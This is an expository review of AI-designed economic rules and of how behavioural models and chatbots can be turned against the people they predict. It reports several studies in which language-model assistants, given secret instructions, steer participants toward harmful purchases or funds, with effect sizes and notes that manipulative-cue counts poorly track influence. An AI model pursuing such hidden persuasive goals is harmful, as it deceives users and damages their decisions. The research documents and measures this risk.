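$$\Pr(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)\big)},$$

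where R is the player's total payout under a rule, measured in multiples of the endowment. The second network learned to divide the fund by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score was the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule, the winner of a simulated tournament among hand-written rules.

The real elections worked in a similar way. Each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted on which to use for some final paid rounds. A rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting tactically. The published version, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, reports that the learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4%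 against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was no reliable advantage.

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. It helps players who start with little and penalises free riders, a combination that doesn't belong to either side of the usual political argument. The team could describe the rule this simply because they deliberately gave the network no memory, so the division depends only on the current round.

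The learned rule also did better than people doing the same job. The team trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the head player had 10 coins and the tail players had 4 each, 62.4% of new players preferred the learned rule to the human referee. The referees were too reluctant to punish head players who contributed too little, and they gave too little to tail players who contributed most of their few coins.

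### Imitated people against rational agents

A simulation with idealised players might have led to an equally good rule, so the team tested whether the human data were necessary. They trained a second rule on agents that try to earn as much as they can, and had 736 new players compare the two. The rule based on imitated people won by 57.2% to 42.8%.

This directly tests the claim that rules fitted to real people work better than rules fitted to ideal ones. The test is fairly well controlled, because the simulations differed only in how the players decided what to contribute. Both kinds of simulated player voted by the same formula, which came from human data.

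The imitation-based rule's whole advantage came from the games with unequal endowments, where the votes work out at 350 to 238, or 59.5%. When everybody started with 10 coins, it received 47.9% of 148 votes, which is not reliably different from half, though with so few votes a true advantage of several points could have gone unnoticed. The team suggests that rational models may describe people well when the starting conditions are fair. With equal endowments, self-interest can also serve the group, because a rule that pays people in proportion to what they contribute gives everyone a reason to contribute everything, and nobody starts out ahead.

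In the unequal games, the rational version of the rule paid out mainly to the tail players and neglected the head player. The real head players soon stopped contributing. In the most unequal games they held 10 of the group's 16 coins, so the fund shrank and everyone suffered, including the tail players. Favouring the tail players still looks like a sound way to win elections, because they outnumber head players by three to one and, in the voting formula, an extra coin counts five times as much for a player with an endowment of 2 as for a player with 10.

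The simulation probably underestimated the loss from neglecting the head player. Its agents knew the rule exactly. After each round, they moved their contributions in whichever direction would have raised their earnings in that round if nobody else had changed theirs. Such agents may back out of a bad deal only gradually, whereas a person who puts in 8 coins and gets 2 back can stop at once, out of calculation or annoyance.

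If that explanation is right, it also limits the result. These agents represent one narrow idea of rationality, short-sighted and often gradual. An agent that thought ahead might have walked away as fast as people did. The experiment shows that, in one game, imitating people produced a more popular rule than one plausible set of assumptions did, though three players in seven preferred the other rule.

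### A common pool that can run dry

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a group can permanently exhaust its shared resources, unlike the investment game, where players receive new coins every round whatever happened in the last one. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round a rule allocates some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units and can't recover once it reaches zero. If the rule allocates all 200, the players can keep 57 between them and return 143, which grows enough to refill the pool. But any one of them can earn more in that round by keeping everything and leaving the others to replenish the pool.

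The simple rules in this experiment mix equal shares with shares that depend on what each player returned in the previous round:

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}.$$

Here e is what player i receives, R is the size of the pool, and c is what a player returned. With w = 1, everyone receives the same amount. Most games under that rule collapsed, and only 5% reached the fortieth and last round with all four players still active. With w = 0, the shares are proportional to past returns. Under that rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who returns nothing once receives nothing afterwards and cannot become active again.

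The team then trained a network on imitated players to maximise the total amount that players kept. Its rule produced a surplus about 150% greater than that of the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones. The surplus was also more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The network's rule was less impressive at keeping everybody in the game. A little over a third of games reached the last round with all four players, compared with 30% under an even mixture of the two simple rules, although that mixture earned the players much less.

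When the pool was full, the network divided it fairly equally. When it was low, the network favoured players who returned a lot and shut out those who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues condensed this into a readable formula, w = (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool and w is the weight given to equal rather than proportional shares. At 90% of capacity w is about 0.1, so the shares are almost entirely proportional, and it reaches one half when the pool is about 97% full. In a second experiment the formula earned players about as much as the network did. Simulations with the imitated players had predicted this, although none of the players' training data came from games under such a rule.

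A network retrained with data from 453 more groups earned players more than the formula but spread the money less evenly. Players nevertheless preferred the formula, which they thought fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because it was explained. The researchers had told one set of players how the formula worked, but had told the other set only that their rule aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

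### Tax policy without human data

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained both the people and the policy by reinforcement learning, with no human data at all. Their simulated economy has four or ten agents, who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A planner sets tax rates for each income bracket at the start of each simulated year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents differ in how much they earn from building a house, and each tries to maximise

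$$u=\frac{M^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,$$

where M is money, L is labour, and η determines how quickly extra money loses its value.

The team first checked the method on a much simpler economy, in which each agent makes a single decision. Economists already use Emmanuel Saez's formula to find the best tax there, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner improved on Saez's formula by 8% on a measure of welfare, and by 12% when the objective was equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

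One reason for the gap is that the agents affect each other. Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated data gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. When the planner raised the tax on the most skilled builder, that agent bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less too, although the tax did not apply to them. The high earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into the low brackets.

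All of these are gains for simulated agents. An earlier version of the AI Economist study did try the taxes on human volunteers, but Tacchetti and colleagues, who include one of the AI Economist's designers, call the results "somewhat equivocal". They also point out that the tax plan in the original study had marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. This is a less serious problem, and only weak evidence against the method, because a tax can be unpopular and still be right. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that their taxes are not ready for use as real policy.

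Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that simulated economies will produce implausible policies unless their agents respond to rules as people do, with the same biases. People may even respond differently to a rule because a machine wrote it, but agents that only maximise money minus effort never do.

### People adapt to new rules

The economist Robert Lucas described a general form of this problem in the 1970s, now known as the Lucas critique. Past data reflect past policies, and people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the design loop's notation, the records contain information about q(a | p₀), behaviour under the old rule, but the designer needs q(a | p), behaviour under the new one. Machine-learning researchers would call this a case of distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a model is used differ from those it learned from.

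Zheng and colleagues say that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to every tax the planner tries. This is true inside the simulation, but the agents adapt to maximise a utility function that the researchers wrote. If people want other things, or learn more slowly, the taxes will suit the agents better than the people. Models that imitate people copy real behaviour, but only under rules those people have already met. Centaur, for example, often kept predicting people's original choices after researchers had changed the instructions.

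Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because a designer needs a good model of people to find the right rule, but needs people to live under that rule to train the model. They add that models trained to imitate people will miss sudden shifts in a group's behaviour. For example, few people want a telephone until enough others have one, and records from before that point contain no sign of the jump in demand.

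Repeating the loop is one way to avoid the paradox, and *HCMD-zero* measures how well it works. The DeepMind team started the investment game with a random rule. They then collected new games under the latest rule, retrained the imitated players and improved the rule, seven times in all. A model trained on data from the first two rounds predicted contributions in the fourth round 23.3% worse than one whose training data included the fourth round. With data from three rounds, the gap was 13.8%. People's behaviour seemed to shift as the rule changed, although the later models also had more data, and the fourth was a larger network.

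The final rule won 54.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It needed only about a quarter as many training games as Democratic AI, and no hand-written rules to compete against during training.

The common-pool experiments give some reason for optimism that a rule can keep working as people adapt to it. The team had people play three games in a row under the second network's rule, and the surplus grew from the first game to the third, while it shrank under the proportional rule. If players had been learning to exploit the network's rule, its advantage should have faded.

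But all these people were adapting within one game that had a fixed set of moves. A taxpayer who dislikes a new tax can hire an accountant, move abroad or help vote the government out, and a model trained on behaviour under the old tax may have had no examples of these responses. Repetition is also much harder outside the laboratory. The whole HCMD-zero study cost about $40,000, but a government can't try seven tax systems to find out how people respond to each. The HCMD-zero team accepts that its method only suits settings where it is safe to let people live under unfinished rules.

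Tacchetti and colleagues note that people who know their behaviour will train the rule may behave differently to steer it. For example, a business has a reason to exaggerate its reaction to this year's tax if it expects next year's to depend on that reaction.

### From games to institutions

Players in Democratic AI earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and those in the common-pool game averaged about £15 an hour. It is unclear how higher stakes would change the results. With a year's income at risk, people might calculate more carefully, which would favour the rational model, or they might care more about being treated fairly, which would favour imitation. Head players also received their 10 coins by chance, and people who believe they have earned their wealth may accept less redistribution. All the players in both experiments came from the UK or the US. Unlike people affected by a real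 policy, they could not talk to each other or form groups.

A different problem is that an objective based on majority voting can sacrifice a minority, as the Democratic AI team acknowledges. The team used votes to avoid deciding for itself what a good outcome is. In its game the minority was the rich player, who was protected by being able to stop contributing, not by the vote. The rule built on rational agents favoured the majority and failed for that reason. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would have no such protection, and the same loop could find a rule that wins elections at its expense.

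A vote also records what people like after a short experience, which may differ from what is good for them. Someone who gives too little weight to the future when saving for a pension is likely to do the same when voting on pension rules. Preferences can differ even from the simplest measure of welfare, money earned. In the common-pool game, players earned more under the network but would have chosen the formula. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They describe the field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

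The experiments described so far ended with online games. Related tools that predict what will happen to individuals, so that an institution can decide what to do about them, give some idea of what can go wrong outside such experiments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. At Georgia State University, an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect. A widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had it, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

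An older trial with job-seekers is the closest of these cases to rule design. Its software estimated which employment programme would help each person most, so it predicted treatment effects, not just outcomes. The researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers access to the software, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. In the investment game, a computer divides the fund exactly as the rule requires, but most public rules are applied by officials who use their own judgement. A simulation of such a rule would have to predict the behaviour of both the officials and the people subject to the rule.

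## Turning the same model against the people it predicts

In an invented example, a streaming service has 1,000 subscribers, 300 of whom want to leave. A behavioural model predicts that 90% of those 300 will cancel if it takes one click, and 50% if it takes six steps. The service must choose between the two designs.

| | One click | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers who leave | 270 | 150 |
| Subscribers who want to leave but still pay | 30 | 150 |
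| All paying subscribers | 730 | 850 |

A designer who serves the subscribers chooses one click to keep the second row as low as possible. If the goal is revenue, the designer chooses six steps to make the third row as high as possible, which brings in an extra £1,200 at £10 a month. Both designers accept the same forecast. Neither needs to know which 300 people want to leave, so population prediction is enough.

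The difference grows with time. If everyone who fails tries again each month with the same chance of success, the 300 will make about 33 unwanted payments in total before they have all left under the one-click design, and about 300 under the other.

A seller who looks further ahead might still choose the one-click design, because the six-step process earns less if it gives the service a bad name and drives away more than about 14% of its paying subscribers. The newspaper readers who avoided trials that renewed automatically show that this can happen. But the seller then treats people well only because doing so is profitable, and only for as long as it remains so.

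### An opponent trained on imitated players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an early version of the design loop and applied it mostly in the harmful direction. Instead of designing a rule, they trained an opponent to steer models of human players towards a result they had chosen, then had it play against new people.

In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square on a screen, and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the opponent decided which squares, if any, would pay. Its goal was to make the player choose one side, the target, as often as possible. The researchers required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game, so that it could not succeed by never rewarding the other side.

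The imitated players came from the records of 484 people. When 157 new people played against the opponent, they chose the target side 70% of the time, although the two sides had equal rewards and there was no obvious reason to favour either. The opponent achieved this by changing only the timing of the rewards. Players collect a reward only if they choose the side that holds it, so two sides with equal rewards can look very unequal to the person playing.

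The opponent had done even better against the imitated players, at 76.4%. Some drop against real people is expected because the opponent, like a rule chosen by simulation, benefits from the model's errors. The researchers suggest that the two groups of people may also have differed.

They also trained an opponent against Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This opponent got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the rate was only 58.1% against simulated players trained on human data. As in the investment game, a model fitted to real people worked better than a theoretical one, this time for steering people's choices.

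The second game tested attention. Players saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The opponent could change only the order. It had learned from 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. They made 9.5 errors on average, while the 139 people who faced the opponent made 11.7. Two extra errors in 350 is a small effect, but the opponent relied entirely on when people in general tend to make mistakes and received no information about the player, not even their earlier responses.

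The third game is the clearest test of how changing the objective matters. A human investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some to a partner, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10, the trustee gets 30, and returning 10 leaves each with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues collected games from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, and trained a model of investors on them. Against this one model they trained two trustees. If x_t is what the investor sends in round t and y_t is what the trustee returns, the first trustee maximised its own earnings and the second maximised equality:

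$$V_{\text{max}}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}(3x_t-y_t),$$

$$V_{\text{fair}}=-\left|\sum_{t=1}^{10}(3x_t-y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{10}(20-x_t+y_t)\right|.$$

Both the selfish and the fair trustee worked on new people. The selfish trustee played 209 investors and earned significantly more than the random or fair trustee. The fair trustee played 155 investors and left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the selfish or random trustee.

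Both trustees made generous repayments when investments were low in the early rounds, because an investor's trust is useful whether the trustee aims to share the gains or keep them. An investor would have had trouble telling from those rounds which trustee they were playing.

All these opponents learned from ordinary play, so they are subject to the same distribution shift as rule designers. Dezfouli and colleagues propose the same remedy, which is to repeat the loop. This may be easier for an exploiter than for a government, because a large website can test a new cancellation page on thousands of visitors in a day.

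### Better decisions and more biased ones

Many organisations now give staff software that recommends a decision and shows which facts counted for and against it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether someone could steer the final decision by changing only the explanation. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. In each task, an AI system gave a recommendation, which the researchers did not alter.

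The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to ordinary explanations. For each task, they trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then searched for the explanation that the network predicted would make a chosen decision most likely.

For the harmful version, the target decisions discriminated between groups. In the reoffending task, for example, the explanations steered people towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. For the helpful version, the target was the best available combination of human and machine judgement, so the explanations encouraged people to follow the AI where it was probably right and overrule it where it was probably wrong. The table compares both versions with standard explanations, which another 603 people saw.

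| Task | People in training data | Harmful version | Helpful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | Less fair (82 people) | More accurate (77) |
| Reoffending | 80 | Less fair (92) | More accurate (84) |
| Biased text | 72 | Less fair (71) | More accurate (69) |
| Toxic text | 42 | Less fair, but only marginally significant (65) | No significant change (46) |

Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing groups' rates of false positives and of false negatives, and each task showed an effect on only one of these measures. Three of the eight results were clearly significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the attacker did not fully succeed. The lack of improvement on toxic text is less surprising, since people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

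The behavioural models behind these results were cheap and not very accurate, predicting between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, where guessing would get about half right. The training data cost roughly $330 at the study's base rate of $1.20 a person. A model of how people respond to one screen may be cheap to build, even though a general model of human behaviour is expensive.

Participants mostly seem to have noticed nothing. Li and Yin asked them to rate the explanations on qualities such as usefulness and transparency, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the altered explanations and the standard ones, except in the toxicity task, where people who saw the harmful version trusted the AI less than those who saw one of the two standard types. The ratings are indirect evidence, because the survey did not ask whether anything looked wrong. Participants also had little to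 check the explanations against. By one measure of how well an explanation fits the AI's recommendation, the harmful explanations scored about as well as that same standard type.

The helpful explanations were no more truthful than the harmful ones. The researchers had chosen both kinds for their effect on the reader, and neither described how the AI had reached its recommendation.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

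A chatbot has learned from human writing how people tend to respond and can adjust to each reply, so it doesn't need a separate behavioural model. Changing its objective can be as simple as adding a few sentences to its instructions.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 233 people discussed three invented decisions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with hidden running costs. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

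One group's assistant tried to help. The second group's assistant had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and the third group's assistant had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three assistants had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

People shifted towards a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions with the manipulative assistants, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper's results section and abstract give different figures). In emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful one. These figures overstate the damage because they include moves from one harmful option to another. Shifts towards the good option are easier to interpret. In financial decisions, 32% of people made such a shift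 with the helpful assistant and about 5% with the manipulative ones. In emotional decisions, 28% did so with the helpful assistant and 12% to 13% with the manipulative ones.

The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people shifted, so the hidden aim seems to have been enough. The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In comments on the financial conversations, 29% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant did not. For the emotional conversations, the figures were 10% and 8%. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Still, at least three-quarters of each group called their manipulative assistant helpful.

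Nobody in this study stood to lose anything by choosing badly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid people according to their choices and gave them a decision with a provably right answer. Participants chose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. Someone who pays in x each period, with a purchase fee β and a final fee α, ends up with

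$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\times G,$$

where G depends only on how the index performs and is the same for both providers. One provider is therefore better however the market moves, but which one depends on x. Take invented fees of 2 per purchase and 5% at the end for provider A, and 6 and 2% for provider B. Someone who pays in 100 should choose A (98 × 0.95 = 93.1, against 94 × 0.98 = 92.1), while someone who pays in 200 should choose B.

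A chatbot told to promote the better provider raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. The same chatbot lowered it by 29.3 points when told to promote the worse one. How far the share could rise or fall depends on how many people would have chosen correctly without advice, so the larger drop doesn't show that misleading people is easier than helping them.

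In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice, but the chatbot was about as influential as before. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people toward whichever provider they promoted, but their effect was 9.9 points smaller than that of the bank's chatbot when they promoted the better provider and 13.6 points smaller when they promoted the worse one.

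### Manipulative attempts and actual influence

An assistant can change someone's mind by manipulating them or by giving them good reasons. Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in a study of its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), measured how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and separately measured how much people's beliefs and actions changed.

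Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. A third read cards that argued for one side. Another third talked to a model with a secret goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive, and the rest talked to a model with explicit instructions to manipulate. The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and ended on the promoted one, calculated from the published counts.

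| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, financial decisions were the easiest to influence. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may help people engage with technical details more than a set of cards does. In the health conversations, participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which makes the model look weaker by comparison. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

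People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the investment study, about 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Talking to either model made people more likely to sign a petition about the policy, but did not significantly increase donations. In the health study, neither model significantly changed what people did.

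In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative cues, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet the instruction to manipulate produced a significantly larger effect in just three of twelve comparisons, all of them about beliefs and none about the policies. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a change of belief, while some other cues were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and a model may well press harder when someone is already resisting.

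Another language model counted the cues. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones, so counting errors may hide part of any real relationship between cues and influence. Even so, the number of cues seems a poor guide to a model's influence. A company could train guilt and false urgency out of its sales assistant and still have one that talks people into the wrong fund.

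The study can't show how much of the influence was manipulation. It compares a conversation with a set of cards, and a model told not to deceive often did about as well as one told to manipulate. Much of the effect may be ordinary persuasion toward a goal the listener doesn't know about.

### Leaving, learning and comparing

Participants in these experiments lacked most of the defences people have in daily life. They had agreed to finish a task. Google DeepMind's participants couldn't leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up or discover that the organisations in the study were fictitious. Sabour and colleagues described products without brand names, so participants couldn't draw on experience or a friend's opinion. Someone about to invest real savings can take time to think and ask someone else, so the laboratory results probably overstate how easily a single conversation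 would sway them.

It is unclear how many people would bother to compare options, since part of the appeal of asking a chatbot is that it saves that work. In a 2026 survey cited by Greubel and colleagues, 43% of 836 British retail investors said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary purchase. They let 2,012 people choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Chatbots that tried to persuade led people to choose sponsored books more often, and Greubel and colleagues report that openly labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. People may be more careful with a pension, because a bad choice matters more than it does with a book.

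To learn from a bad choice, people need to face it repeatedly and see the result. The selfish trustee repaid nothing in the tenth round because it was the last, and a shop that depends on regular customers can't behave like that for long. But someone who picks the worse of two index funds may never find out, because their fund still grows and they don't see the better one's returns. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of online platforms, in which AI that learns which products look better than they are benefits users if the misleading impression fades quickly but harms them if it lasts.

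In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. Ethics rules prevent researchers from causing serious harm, and Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, which probably removed some of the people most at risk. Each participant interacted with the system only once, and briefly. A company can observe the same customer for years and keep using whatever works, and it can profit from an effect much smaller than any of these studies could detect.

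Customers' freedom to leave also depends on who designs the cancellation process. The 150 people stuck in the six-step process already know they don't want the service, and may have found a better one, but the seller has used the forecast to decide how hard it is for them to leave.

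## Exploiting customers' predictable mistakes

A rival with a fairer contract may not win customers from a company that traps its subscribers, because customers compare contracts by what they expect to do. Someone who expects to cancel a free trial in time sees no reason to pay more for one that ends by itself. Competition can therefore favour the company whose contract would be best for customers if they behaved as they expect to.

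### Paying for visits that never happen

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit, and two of the clubs sold a ten-visit pass for $100. People who paid a full monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less by the visit. The average loss was about $600 of the roughly $1,400 paid over a membership.

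Members misjudged how often they would go. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17. A flat fee might make sense for someone who wants every visit to be free so that there is no excuse for staying at home, but such a person would know roughly how often they would go. Members were also slow to leave, with an average of 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of the contract. At the full monthly fee of $70 to $85, that delay costs $160 to $200.

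Members on monthly contracts paid more for the right to leave at any time, since an annual contract cost only ten months' fees. Yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, apparently because monthly contracts continued until members cancelled them, while annual contracts expired. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that pressure from sales staff could account for most of their findings, but they think overconfidence is the simplest explanation.

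The same figures show why a club would want to sell flat fees. Suppose it charges by the visit and cuts the price by $1. A member who expects to make 9.5 visits a month will accept a monthly fee $9.50 higher in return. If visits stay at 4.17 a month, the cut costs the club only $4.17, so it gains $5.33 a month from each such member. It gains again with each further $1 cut until visits are free. A rival that charges $10 a visit can't easily win this member over. The member expects to pay the rival $95 a month, so a flat fee of $75 looks like a bargain, even though the member's actual visits would cost only about $42 at the rival's price.

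The two economists extended this reasoning to other products in their theoretical work. When customers overestimate their self-control, companies profit most by charging less than cost for the use of products whose benefits come later, such as gyms, and more than cost for the use of products whose drawbacks come later, such as credit cards. In both cases, companies gain by making it hard to switch and by delaying some charges.

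Customers' mistakes can do more harm with credit than with gym memberships, because the losses can grow. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010), lenders compete for borrowers who want money now and believe they will repay on time. The lenders offer cheap terms to anyone who keeps to the schedule and charge large penalties for falling behind. Borrowers who misjudge themselves borrow too much, put off repaying and pay the penalties. Competition lowers the price of repaying on schedule but not the penalties, because borrowers who expect to repay on time don't choose a lender for its lower penalties.

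Customers who discover what their contract really costs can still benefit from competition by switching. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models customers who keep putting off switching, and cites evidence of people staying on bad contracts for energy, health insurance and credit cards.

### Why a rival may gain nothing by explaining

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) looked at products with add-ons that some buyers ignore when they choose, such as printer ink or hotel extras. They asked why no competitor advertises the truth about these add-ons.

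In an invented town, a hotel room costs £100 to provide. Every hotel charges £30 for parking, which costs the hotel nothing. Half the guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and pay the charge. The others know about it and park down the road, at a cost of £5 in money and trouble. Parking brings in £15 per guest on average, so competition pushes the price of a room down to £85. The total cost is £115 for unwary guests and £90 for informed guests.

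Now a new hotel opens, charges £100 with free parking, and advertises that its rivals overcharge. The advertisement teaches unwary guests that parking at the old hotels is expensive and that they can avoid it. Their cheapest option is now to stay at an old hotel and park on the street down the road, for £90, so the new hotel has paid for the advertisement without gaining any guests. The old hotels have no reason to warn guests about parking either, since each guest they inform pays only £85 for a room that costs the hotel £100.

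Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It holds as long as the discount that unwary guests pay for is worth more to an informed guest than the trouble of avoiding the charge. If a fraction α of guests are unwary, p is the price of the add-on and e is the cost of avoiding it, the condition is

$$\alpha p > e.$$

Here, more than one guest in six (5/30) must be unwary. If fewer were, the new hotel would be cheaper for informed guests and would attract them.

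The hotels in this example make no profit from the trick, because competition makes them pass the money on to informed guests. Neither the hotels nor these guests have reason to complain, so the practice is hard to get rid of. But this argument depends on how many customers fail to anticipate the charge. When a newspaper offered automatic renewal, most of the readers who were prone to inertia did anticipate being charged, and the newspaper ended up with fewer subscribers.

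### When more data helps customers and when it harms them

The gym, the lender and the hotel only need to know how people behave on average. Acemoglu and colleagues ask what changes when an online platform can also tell which products will mislead a particular kind of user.

In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the user can find out which only by using it. A bad product eventually produces bad news, which a good product never does. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something hides the bad news for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that let new players win. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts longer when ρ is small. The platform always charges what the user currently believes the product is worth.

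Before the platform has better data, it knows no more than the user. The user understands that gloss exists and adjusts for it, so prices are right on average and the user breaks even. With better data, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar users which products are glossy. The user doesn't realise this, so they learn nothing from which products the platform offers.

Some invented numbers show how this can go either way. A good product is worth £10 a month and a bad one nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The platform has two products that look the same to the user, who will pay £5 for either. It knows that product A is glossy, and therefore bad. Product B is not glossy, which raises the chance that it is good to

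$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If gloss lasts for years, the platform does better by selling A. The user gets no bad news and becomes more confident, so the price climbs from £5 towards £6.67, although the product is worthless. B would sell for the same price, but a third of the time it turns out to be bad and the user stops buying. If gloss wears off within days, A is certain to disappoint the user, so the platform offers B. The user then initially pays £5 for something worth £6.67 on average.

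The platform's profits rise in both cases, but the user gains if gloss is short-lived and loses if it is long-lived. When gloss is long-lived, a wider choice makes the user even worse off if they know little about which products are good. With the numbers above, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to promote is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

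The harmful result depends heavily on users never realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if users understood this, they could treat any surprising recommendation as a sign of manipulation, and the platform might then be unable to use its information at all. The model also leaves out rival platforms, and it assumes that the data reveal gloss but give no direct information about quality, which limits how helpful the platform could be. The paper does not estimate how long gloss lasts in any real market.

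### Pricing by preference and pricing by mistake

The platform in that model chooses what to offer, but a seller can also use a prediction to choose the price. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, argue that the effect on customers depends on why they are willing to pay. One person may pay a lot for a product because they value it highly, and another because they are mistaken about it.

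In the invented example below, a product costs £40 to make. The last two columns compare charging everyone £70 with charging each customer the most they would pay.

| Customer | Thinks it is worth | Really worth | Gain at £70 | Gain at a personal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £100 | £100 | £30 | £0 |
| Ben | £60 | £60 | Does not buy | £0 |
| Cara | £90 | £30 | −£40 | −£60 |

Personal pricing transfers Ann's £30 to the seller. It also creates a sale to Ben, who was priced out before, and that sale produces £20 of value, though the seller keeps all of it. The practice has some merit if Ben is poorer than Ann, or if competition forces the seller to share some of the gain.

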